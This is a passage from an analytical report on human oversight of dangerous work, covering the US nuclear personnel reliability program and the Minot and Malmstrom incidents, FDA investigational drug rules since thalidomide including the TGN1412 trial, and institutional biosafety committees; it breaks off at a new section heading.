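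Over the 16 years the services decertified 66,133 people, an average of 4.0 per cent of those enrolled each year. At that rate, about one person in nine would lose their certificate during a three-year posting. Drug abuse was the most common reason, accounting for 30 per cent of removals. Abrams credited most of the later decline to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

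The removal rate does not measure how many unreliable people the program missed, because a person is removed only if someone notices a problem. The rate would be 3 per cent if 3 per cent of members were unreliable and commanders found them all, or if 6 per cent were unreliable and commanders found half. A falling rate may therefore mean better recruits or less attentive commanders. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had grown lax, but the counts alone could not have revealed it.

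Abrams drew a stronger conclusion in the other direction, that at least 1,900 unstable people were on duty at any one time in 1990. This does not follow either, because 1,900 is the number removed over the whole year. If each had served six months with a problem before removal, about 950 would have been on duty at a given moment, plus an unknown number who were never caught. When Abrams made a similar argument in 1985, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with its program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Neither side had an independent measure of how many unstable people the program missed.

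Some of the program's failures came to light through violence. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine certified under the program killed himself in a guard tower at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. He had talked of suicide for weeks, and nobody had reported it. A year later, according to the Navy, a missile technician from the same base killed two crewmates and a shop clerk. Navy investigators learned that people knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors had heard none of this. Neither man attacked a weapon, but the cases show that peer reporting, which the program relies on most, can fail even when the signs are plain.

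The program also excluded some people who posed little lasting risk. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom the program had earlier removed or turned down, and 2,628 (83 per cent) regained eligibility. According to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the original grounds could include an injury that had since healed, or poor performance after hypnosis, which the program no longer treated as grounds for exclusion.

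GAO reports that 10,603 people were enrolled at the end of 2016, but does not give yearly removals. By then the Air Force had moved its guards to a separate scheme that covered 36,464 people, including guards at bases without nuclear weapons, so the enrolment figure is not comparable with the one for 1990.

### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew believed all the missiles on board were inert. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups at Minot should have checked the payload. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel under the retired general Larry Welch, found that they had not followed the procedure. The last check fell to an officer of the bomber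 crew, who inspected only one of the two pylons, the one with the inert missiles. The aircraft stood at Barksdale for nine hours before the crew that came to unload it noticed the warheads.

The two-person rule protects a nuclear weapon only when the people around it know that it is one. At Minot, the first group mistook the missiles for inert ones, later groups did the same, and people stopped following the special rules for nuclear weapons. No one had to be disloyal or alone with the missiles for this to happen. The reliability program judges character and health, so it could not have prevented this mistake.

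Several checks can add little protection if a shared cause can make them all fail. If four groups each miss an error once in 100 times and their failures are independent, all four will miss it once in 100 million times. But if a shared cause, such as a habit of trusting the previous group, makes them all fail together once in 1,000 times, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, however many groups there are. These numbers are invented, but the second case resembles Minot more closely. Dumas (2001) had already argued that moving control from individuals to groups does not by itself guard against error, illness or malice. He listed boredom, routine, isolation and prolonged stress as causes of unreliability, and members of the same crew usually share all of these.

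The U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) called nuclear safety and security sound but in need of strengthening, and blamed a loss of focus and expertise since 1991. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, Welch was harsher about the inspections, telling senators that their scope had shrunk until they no longer really demonstrated that units were ready. Inspectors had been visiting the base all along without finding the weakness.

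### Malmstrom, 2014

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test on procedures. Some had texted the answers to others. The Air Force first implicated 34 officers, including some who had known and kept quiet, and by the end of the month it had implicated 92, about half of the base's launch officers. It took them off launch duty and later removed nine officers from leadership posts.

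No one accused the officers of mishandling a weapon, and a launch would still have needed an authenticated order. But continuing evaluation failed. Each officer held a certificate that required integrity and reporting colleagues' misconduct, yet investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into drug offences.

This time the officers shared a motive. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but many believed anything less than a perfect score would harm their careers, and Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said the pressure had created a climate of fear. Launch officers work in pairs, and half of them were implicated. Random pairing would therefore have put two implicated officers together in about a quarter of the crews, and neither would have had much reason to report the other.

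The Pentagon ordered two reviews that year. According to GAO, one found that units had already reported many of the problems in their own assessments, but senior leaders did not know the assessments' conclusions. The other recommended that inspectors examine how commanders learn of problems instead of auditing reliability records. Inspectors now rely more on asking staff questions and presenting them with scenarios.

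### Do more guards make a weapon safer?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued since the 1990s that adding safeguards can make things worse. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described how officers at Malmstrom rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by improvising around the requirement for a second launch centre. In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, he set out three ways redundancy can backfire. An added part can introduce a new cause of failure that disables the others, people may shirk because they assume a colleague will do the job, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

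His most striking example is guards, because any guard could be the thief. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, a force of 10 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one disloyal guard, and a force of 100 has a nearly 10 per cent chance.

Other scholars are more hopeful. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts, as a spare brake does for a car. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that overlapping checks, constant training and open reporting of errors went with very few serious accidents. La Porte complained that Sagan had turned this work into a theory, when his group had described how such organisations operate and had not promised that redundancy would prevent every accident.

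Much of the disagreement is about what the extra person can do. Requiring a second key-holder's consent makes a lone traitor's task harder, because the traitor then needs an accomplice, but adding a guard who can enter the vault independently adds another person who could be a traitor. Sagan's arithmetic applies to the added guard, so his argument does not require rejecting the two-person rule. Landau's argument depends on failures being independent, which they were not at Minot. The absence of any known unauthorised nuclear explosion supports the optimists, but such an event would be so rare that decades without one cannot establish how large the risk is.

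Later reviewers of the Air Force often favoured fewer layers of checks. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that, three and a half years after Minot, the Board advised cutting inspections of bomber and missile units. The 2014 reviewers judged it redundant to hold nuclear guards to two reliability schemes at once, and in 2016 the Air Force dropped the personnel reliability program for them. It kept the scheme that governs who may carry a gun, after adding the Pentagon's nine essential reliability tests to it. Officials told GAO that the change had eased staff shortages, but they had not yet reviewed its effectiveness.

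## Investigational drugs since thalidomide, 1962

Until 1962, American drug companies supervised untested drugs far more loosely than military commanders supervise the people they allow near nuclear weapons. A company could send pills to doctors around the country to try on their patients, and nobody had to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The reporter Gardiner Harris described this practice in The Diane Rehm Show's *Thalidomide and FDA* (2010), saying the doctors used no control groups and simply asked their patients how they felt.

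In 1960 Richardson-Merrell, a Cincinnati company, applied to the FDA to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company filed its application unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, kept objecting that the evidence of safety was incomplete. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it in early pregnancy, and its German maker withdrew it. The FDA never approved Richardson-Merrell's application.

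Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. Seventeen of the pregnant patients later reported babies with deformities.

These figures are minimums because when FDA inspectors tried to interview every doctor who had received the drug, some were on holiday, some denied handing it out and others refused to talk. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an account by a survivors' group, puts the total supply at 5 million doses. It also notes that the FDA at first announced, wrongly, that no woman in the trials had had an affected baby. Harris, too, said nobody really knew how much of the drug was in the country.

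Kelsey's review protected people who might have bought thalidomide in a pharmacy, but not the patients who took it in trials, because the FDA had almost no authority over clinical trials.

### What Congress changed

In July 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver, whose bill on the drug industry was losing momentum, told the press about thalidomide. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that autumn. A company now had to show that its drug was effective as well as safe, and had to wait for FDA approval before selling it instead of, in effect, just notifying the agency.

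The amendments also let the FDA demand the results of animal tests before researchers tested a drug on people, and they required researchers to obtain their subjects' consent. Researchers could skip consent if obtaining it was not feasible or seemed to be against the subject's interests, but later rules narrowed this exception.

The FDA's rules of 1963 required a company to file a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug" before testing a new drug on people. Today's filing is called an investigational new drug application (IND), but the regulations in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* still treat the two names as synonyms. The old name describes the legal form better. A company may not normally ship an unapproved drug, and the filing is a notice that exempts it from that ban for research, subject to a long list of conditions.

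### From animals to the first volunteer

A company with a compound that lowers blood pressure in rats does not need an investigational new drug application (IND) while it tests the compound only in cells and laboratory animals. It needs one before it gives the compound to the first human subject, whether or not it ever intends to sell the drug.

Before testing a drug in people, the company must collect evidence that the trial would be reasonably safe. It tests for toxic effects from single and repeated doses and, depending on the drug and the stage of research, for effects on reproduction and the developing fetus. It must name the people who judged the results good enough to begin the trial and say where inspectors can see the records. The rules for pathogens and pesticides also require the applicant to produce the evidence.

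The IND contains these results, the drug's composition and manufacture, a plan for the coming year and a protocol for each study. Each protocol sets out who may take part, what dose they will receive and how doctors will monitor them. The company must also report whether any country has withdrawn the drug for safety reasons. Richardson-Merrell learned of thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany in November 1961, months before the American public heard of it.

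The IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner with the FDA's permission, unless the FDA objects. However, for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, the company must wait for written authorisation.

In addition to the FDA's review, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that oversees research on human subjects, must approve each study and keep reviewing it, though boards have sometimes let bad drug and device studies through. Researchers must also obtain informed consent from the volunteers. A doctor may not give anyone the compound until all of this is in place.

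### Three phases

The trials then usually proceed in three phases, each with more people than the last.

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Learn how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether it works in patients with the condition, and find common short-term risks |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh benefits against risks and gather the information that doctors will need |

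Drug trials proceed in phases, which expose more people only as evidence accumulates. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide without this staged testing. The FDA's review focuses on the subjects' safety in phase 1, and in phases 2 and 3 it also considers whether the study is good enough to support a later application for approval.

To run a new study of the same drug, the company amends its IND. It doesn't have to wait another 30 days, and may start the study once it has sent the protocol to the FDA and the review board has approved it. A protocol change that significantly affects safety follows the same route, and the regulations list any dose above the protocol's limit as an example. A company therefore cannot treat a higher dose as a minor matter, the way the Idaho office treated SL-1's extra power. If subjects are in immediate danger, the researchers may change the protocol at once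 and report the change afterwards.

A company testing a drug must tell the FDA within 7 calendar days of learning of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, and it must warn all the doctors who are testing the drug. The 15-day rule also covers worrying results from animal tests and from other companies' studies. Once a year, the company reports on every study and lists each subject who died, with the cause.

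These deadlines depend on the company's judgement. It decides whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused a reaction, and the 15 days start only when it has decided that the event qualifies. A company that wants favourable results can delay a report by deciding slowly. The regulations partly address this by requiring companies to investigate promptly and to report whenever combined data show that an event is more common among people taking the drug than in a comparison group.

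### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order that stops a trial or keeps it from starting. If a study has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is running, it may not enroll new subjects, and those already in it should stop taking the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

The FDA may hold a phase 1 trial on any of these grounds:

- the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
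- the researchers are not qualified;
- the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading or incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to judge the risk;
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease and shuts out men or women because they might have children.

In phases 2 and 3, the FDA may also hold a study whose design clearly cannot meet its aims.

Unless subjects are in immediate and serious danger, FDA staff try to settle the problem with the company before they order a hold. They can give the order by telephone and must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has sent a complete answer, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If it misses that deadline, the trial still cannot start, whereas a trial under a new application can start if the FDA does not respond. For persistent or serious problems, the FDA can also terminate the IND.

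A pilot study by FDA staff found that the agency's main drug centre received 1,410 first applications in the 2013 fiscal year and put 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of the 125 became active within a year. The most common reasons for the holds concerned chemistry and manufacturing, followed by trial design and then animal toxicity. Commercial and academic applications fared about equally. In FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, one of the researchers said the study was meant to help companies avoid common mistakes.

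The study describes the first review well, but it cannot show how much harm the review prevents. Nobody knows what would have happened if the 125 trials had not been put on hold, or how many of the other 1,285 harmed people. The count leaves out holds on trials already under way, problems that companies fixed after a telephone call, and weak applications that companies never sent because they expected a refusal. A low rate of holds could mean that companies prepare well or that reviewers miss problems. The Pentagon's removal rates are ambiguous in much the same way.

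Later counts cover clinical holds at every stage. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2024), FDA records obtained by the Wall Street Journal show 747 holds in 2022, compared with an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021. From 2014 to 2021, holds rose by 66 per cent and applications by 43 per cent, so holds per application rose by about a sixth. This may reflect stricter reviewers, riskier drugs or poorer applications.

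### TGN1412, London, 2006

In March 2006 a British trial injured six healthy volunteers, although the regulator and an ethics committee had approved it. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attached to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, white blood cells that direct immune responses. Unlike the many antibody drugs that block their target, TGN1412 switched T cells on, and no one had given a drug of this kind to people before.

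TeGenero chose the first dose by the usual method, which starts from the highest dose that causes no visible harm in animals. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks. Adjusted for body size, the equivalent dose in people was 16 milligrams per kilogram. The usual tenfold safety margin would have given 1.6. TeGenero used a 160-fold margin and arrived at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

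That looked very cautious, but the calculation ignored what the drug did. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, started from the drug's target instead. A man weighing 70 kilograms would receive 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar. TGN1412 occupies half of its targets at about 1.9 nanomolar. The share occupied is roughly the concentration divided by the sum of these two numbers:

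18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.9) ≈ 0.9

The first dose would therefore have occupied about 90 per cent of the CD28 molecules. This can be reasonable for a drug that blocks its target, but a drug that activates cells may set off a strong response at far lower occupancy. Sims suggested occupying less than 10 per cent, which meant a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. Laboratory tests of a related antibody on human T cells suggested a dose of about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram. Sims did the calculation after the accident, but the cell tests dated from 2003.

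The trial's timing made things worse. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the six infusions began between 8 and 9 a.m. on 13 March, an average of 12 minutes apart. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after an infusion, so all six men already had the drug in their blood by the time the first could have shown any. Two other volunteers received a placebo.

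By midnight all six men were in hospital and needed intensive care. Their immune systems had released a flood of signalling proteins, a reaction called a cytokine storm. They survived, but several organs failed, and surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*, 2006). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) suspended the trial the next day.

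The reviewers had given the danger some attention. TeGenero had mentioned a cytokine storm in its papers and rated the risk as low. The ethics committee asked about the volunteers' high pay, screening for tuberculosis and HIV, and advice from an immunologist. But neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor questioned how soon after one another the men would receive the drug. In November 2005, a month before TeGenero applied, the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned in a report that a drug can be so specific to humans that it does little in test animals. Several MHRA staff had contributed to that report in a personal capacity.

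An MHRA investigation found that the trial had followed its protocol, with the correct dose and no sign of contamination (BMJ, *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*). A government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff concluded that the animal and laboratory studies met the rules but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans" (Science|Business, *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*). Scientists later attributed this failure to differences between human and monkey T cells. Researchers had probably also underestimated the role of the other end of the antibody, which binds to different immune cells (*Living in LALA land?*).

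This case suggests that stricter approval rules are not enough on their own. The MHRA had to approve the trial before it started, while American rules would have let it go ahead after 30 days if the regulator did not object. But the reviewers used the ordinary test for a safe dose, which did not work for this drug.

Duff's group made 22 recommendations. For trials of this kind, it recommended that researchers give the drug to one person first and wait before treating anyone else. It also recommended that regulators seek outside advice on higher-risk drugs, and that companies consider more than animal toxicity when choosing a dose. The Royal Statistical Society's working party proposed that the company and the regulator each rate the risk separately, and that healthy volunteers not take part when the risk was high.

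The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

Spacing out volunteers' first doses can limit injuries even when nobody understands the drug, but only if harm comes quickly. A two-hour wait in London would probably have left one man injured instead of six. The Rennes volunteers received the drug daily and the first man fell ill after several days, so a wait of a few hours between volunteers would have made little difference.

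### Why companies comply

FDA staff do not attend most trials, and they depend on companies to report bad news. Companies usually have a strong reason to do so, because they will later need the FDA's permission to sell the drug and the trials are their evidence. A company that hides a death may lose years of work if the FDA finds out. The FDA can also end an IND because it contains an untrue statement.

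The regulations strengthen this incentive by making it hard to earn money from an unapproved drug. The company may not sell the drug, test-market it or advertise it as safe or effective. It may charge trial subjects only with the FDA's written permission and only for direct costs, such as manufacture. The drug therefore mostly costs the company money until approval, and every month on hold delays the first sale.

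The FDA can also give companies an incentive to cooperate. Towards the end of phase 2, a company can meet officials to agree on the design of its main studies. If it then follows that design, the FDA presumes that the design is good enough for an approval decision, unless the science changes significantly.

In 1960, a company's desire for approval did not by itself give the FDA leverage over how it tested a drug. Richardson-Merrell was sending thalidomide tablets to doctors while its application was before the agency. The FDA could have held these trials against the company only if it had known about them, and no rule required the company to report them. The FDA has leverage now because companies must file an investigational new drug application (IND), so the agency learns about trials while it can still withhold approval.

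The leverage still has limits. A university researcher who uses a drug to study the body may never want to sell it, and a company that has given up on a drug has less to lose. The leverage also cannot correct an honest mistake like TeGenero's, since that company had every reason to want a safe trial.

The FDA's leverage also weakens when companies run early trials abroad. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026) lists a loss of FDA influence among the consequences. Some members of Congress want to bar the FDA from considering certain Chinese clinical data in support of an IND, citing patient safety, human rights and government influence (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026)). A ban would extend the FDA's leverage to trials that American inspectors find hard to reach,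 but it would also exclude any good data from those trials.

### Faster first trials, 2025–2026

The FDA now regards the route to a first trial as too slow. According to FDA (2026), first-in-human trials can take up to two years in the United States, and companies complete them much faster in China and Australia. Under Australia's notification scheme, an ethics committee does the main review and the national regulator receives only a notice. *Operation TrialBlazer*, the Department of Health and Human Services' plan for clinical trials, puts the time from final protocol to trial start in Australia at under 70 days. In June 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), which Congress created to support the FDA, proposed a notification route for American phase 1 trials.

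The 30-day wait can account for only a small part of two years. The FDA's plans focus more on preparation. Some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first trial needs, and the FDA estimates that sending only the required data could save them 6 to 12 months. It has put clearer requirements online and opened a contact centre for questions. Manufacturing data seems a sensible place to start, since manufacturing was the most common reason for holds in 2013.

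The FDA is also moving away from animal tests. In April 2025 it published a plan to reduce them, and FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) lists among the results the end of unnecessary six-month primate studies for antibody drugs. In September 2026 the agency issued a rule that replaces references to animal tests in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical", without changing the standard of evidence. A new draft guidance recommends computer models for setting first doses, mainly for drugs that should be started at the lowest dose expected to have any effect, the approach Sims applied to TGN1412.

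The TGN1412 case supports part of this policy, because tests in monkeys had wrongly suggested that the drug was safe. It also shows how hard it can be to replace animal tests. A team of 20 British researchers needed six months to reproduce the reaction in human cells, even though they already knew which reaction to look for.

The most contested change is the Expedited IND Pilot, whose final design the FDA announced on 15 September 2026. Each company gets advice on its application from a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital, a contract research firm or a regulatory adviser. FDA reviewers look at each part of the application as it is finished. The FDA hopes to find problems earlier and so order fewer holds. Applications to join the pilot were due by 30 October, and the FDA planned to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by 18 December, according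 to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*.

The legal standards stay the same, and the FDA still decides whether to put a trial on hold. The concern is what follows the pilot, which the FDA has suggested could lead to formal accreditation of these institutions. Contract research firms and regulatory advisers get their income from drug companies, and the company and its adviser apply together. The FDA has set conflict-of-interest requirements, but if it came to rely on the advisers' judgement instead of its own, people paid by the industry would be doing part of the first review.

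In a July comment, *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the nonprofit National Center for Health Research opposed the pilot as first proposed but accepted that collaboration could improve applications. Drug industry groups instead asked the FDA to explain more clearly what the institutions were supposed to do, Eglovitch reported in August in *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (2026).

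## Biosafety committees for laboratory research since 1976

The FDA can discipline a drug company because the company needs its approval to sell. The biologists who learned to move genes between organisms in the early 1970s mostly had nothing to sell, but many relied on government grants, which became the basis for American oversight of their work. An institution that accepts the money must have a local committee review the experiments, under rules that grew out of the scientists' own proposals.

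### A voluntary pause, 1974–1976

Researchers at Stanford University, including Paul Berg and Janet Mertz, had developed a way to insert foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a panel of scientists led by Berg warned in the journal *Science* that some of the new molecules might be dangerous. The panel asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. It had no power to enforce the request, but few laboratories could do such work yet, and the pause was meant to last only until scientists in the field had met to discuss it.

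That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes the participants as mostly senior scientists, with a few lawyers and officials, although some people had wanted laboratory technicians and cleaners to attend. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk, and the official summary did not contain the word "regulation".

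In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into its Guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a stricter alternative, an independent commission with legal power over genetic engineering, but the major scientific organisations successfully campaigned against it. The historian Susan Wright concluded in 2001 that the aim had been self-governance.

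### Cambridge sets its own terms

When Harvard was planning a new virus and genetics laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing. Councillor David Clem objected that the country was trusting one agency "with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research" to also regulate that research. Less than two years earlier, Congress had voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission because it combined the same roles.

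The Cambridge city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents from outside the field to study them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead under somewhat stricter conditions than those in the NIH Guidelines. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that adopted this recommendation and gave the Guidelines the force of law within Cambridge. Few other cities passed similar ordinances.

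### How a committee reviews an experiment

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews recombinant-DNA and similar research at a US institution. It has at least five members, who together must know enough about the technology to judge its risks. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, and Tulane University requires its outside members to represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. Members may not review projects that they work on or have a financial stake in.

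The committee first considers the organism, which the Guidelines place in one of four risk groups. Risk Group 1 microbes do not make healthy adults ill. Risk Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious, and include human adenoviruses (NIH 2013), a common cause of colds. Risk Group 3 microbes cause serious or fatal disease for which treatment or prevention may exist. Risk Group 4 microbes, such as ebolavirus, cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no treatment or prevention.

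Containment levels, also numbered from 1 to 4, describe the laboratory. At level 1 people work on an open bench, and at level 4 they wear sealed suits or handle everything inside sealed cabinets. A Risk Group 3 microbe normally goes into a level 3 laboratory, but the committee can require stricter containment if the experiment could make the microbe more dangerous. Under the current rules, the committee needs NIH's approval to allow less containment.

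An experiment's type determines how much review it needs before it starts. The tiers below combine the Guidelines with a summary by MTSU (2026), a university in Tennessee.

| Experiment | What must happen first |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment | The NIH director and the committee approve |
| Cloning genes for toxins that kill at under 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, such as botulinum toxin | NIH staff and the committee approve |
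| Putting recombinant DNA into human volunteers | The committee approves |
| Altering microbes in Risk Groups 2 to 4 | The committee approves |
| Lower-risk work that is not exempt | The researcher notifies the committee on starting |
| Listed exempt work | Nothing |

The fifth tier is looser than the notices described earlier because the researcher does not have to wait. The federal tiers are narrow and have shrunk. An NIH advisory committee used to examine gene-transfer trials in people, but in 2018 NIH proposed ending that review, and it did so the next year.

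Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the biosafety committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark how it reviewed research. Researchers submitted protocols of 50 to 100 pages, and he gave each one to members who knew the subject, or to an expert elsewhere if no member did. The committee then discussed the researcher's experience, the laboratory and the staff's training.

### The duty comes with the money

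Compliance with the Guidelines is a condition of NIH funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they cover all research with these molecules at any organisation that receives NIH support for such work, including projects funded by others. Such a university therefore cannot avoid the Guidelines by finding a private donor for a risky project. In *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, NIH warned institutions that if they break the rules, it can suspend or end their funding for this research, or require prior federal approval for any or all of their recombinant-DNA projects.

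A company without NIH money can alter a bacterium in its own laboratory without a biosafety committee, unless another rule applies. Federal law does control certain pathogens regardless of who holds them, and the FDA reviews trials in people. Boston and Cambridge require everyone who does recombinant-DNA research in the city to maintain a committee, regardless of funding.

Many companies and clinics need committees because they take part in gene-therapy or vaccine research covered by the Guidelines, and they often hire outside firms to run them. Undark reported that by 2022 three firms together ran more than 1,000 committees. One charged about $6,000 a year. Another, Advarra, used the same core experts on hundreds of committees, added local members in each city, and aimed to review a proposal within six working days. Critics suspect that a firm known for rejecting proposals would lose customers.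 Daniel Eisenman of Advarra replied that members' pay does not depend on their decisions and that rubber-stamping would ruin the firm's reputation.

### Asking for the minutes

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small group opposed to biological weapons called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes. The Guidelines require committees to give their minutes to the public on request. Hammond told Undark that many universities refused and that some committees hardly seemed to exist. Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, could not show him any record that its committee had ever met.

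The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* describes a survey of 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies, of which Hammond's group rated fewer than 5 per cent (at most 21) "adequate" on openness. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) puts the number he evaluated at 218, but covers only colleges and universities. The committees and the NIH office that investigated his complaints responded that many universities had misunderstood broadly written rules. NIH had sent the committees a memo on minutes and public access in May 2004 (Patterson 2004, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*).

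Hammond was a campaigner who set the grades himself, and he was measuring access to minutes, which a careful committee might still withhold. But a committee that never meets cannot review research, and other researchers found similar gaps when they surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, before Hammond's survey, and in 2007 and 2010. Many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many approved research without the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. Undark does not give the number of replies, so the proportion is unknown, and institutions with no working committee were probably the least likely to answer.

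In late 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for their biosafety committees' minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. None had sent minutes after six weeks. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after almost five months. At the meetings the reporter attended, though, members debated the proposals seriously. At Columbia University, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses could keep them from mixing.

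### Colleagues judging colleagues

One argument for local review is that people who work in a building know which laboratory is careless and which freezer fails. A distant agency could hardly match that knowledge for thousands of mostly harmless experiments. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, also argues that institutions have good reason to want a strong committee, since a weak one can cause them a great deal of trouble. In her experience, poor programmes are rare.

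Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objects that institutions judge research they themselves want done. The conflict-of-interest rule does not remove this problem, because it covers only a member's own projects, not those of a friend or superior. When Adelman became chair, he did not yet have tenure, which depended on the approval of senior professors, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. Still, Ebright has sat on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and thinks it works well.

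The surveys cannot settle this argument because nobody has good data on whether committees prevent accidents. They do show that some committees barely functioned for years before anyone outside noticed. A few federal inspections would have found this without replacing any local experts. In 2007, NIH found that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. But Jessica Tucker, then an NIH official, told Undark that NIH did not audit committees because that was not its role as a funder. Pearson (2007) had asked Congress to require national licences, audits and incident reports for laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4.

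In Boston, all research at biosafety level 3 or 4 needs approval from a committee that the city's health commission convenes, as well as from the institution's own biosafety committee. Kate Mellouk of Boston University, which runs a level 4 laboratory, said that the local rules cause delays and do not necessarily make anyone safer. The commission replied that its laboratory inspections give an assurance that federal oversight alone cannot.

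### NIH's plan to replace the Guidelines

NIH has made the most progress on openness. Since June 2025 it has published the members of every registered committee, and it expects institutions to post committee minutes online. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the rules from recombinant DNA to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards. Growing unmodified tuberculosis bacteria, which the Guidelines do not cover, would then require review. The rules would also apply to every institution that receives any NIH funding, even if NIH funds none of its work with biohazards.

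NIH (2026) compares the main trade-offs in a table. Institutions would need NIH's approval of a written assurance every four years. They would have to post all incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that NIH would no longer receive. In exchange, one member or a small group could approve specified low-risk work, such as research with unmodified Risk Group 2 microbes. This would permit some of the shortcuts that the surveys counted as violations. The change is reasonable if it leaves the committee more time for dangerous proposals, but it also makes the first decision about which proposals are dangerous more important.

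ABSA International (2026), the professional body for biosafety specialists, had asked NIH in March to distinguish clearly between what it requires and what it leaves to local oversight. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still listed the draft as under consideration, so the Guidelines remain in force.

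### Research that could make a pathogen more dangerous

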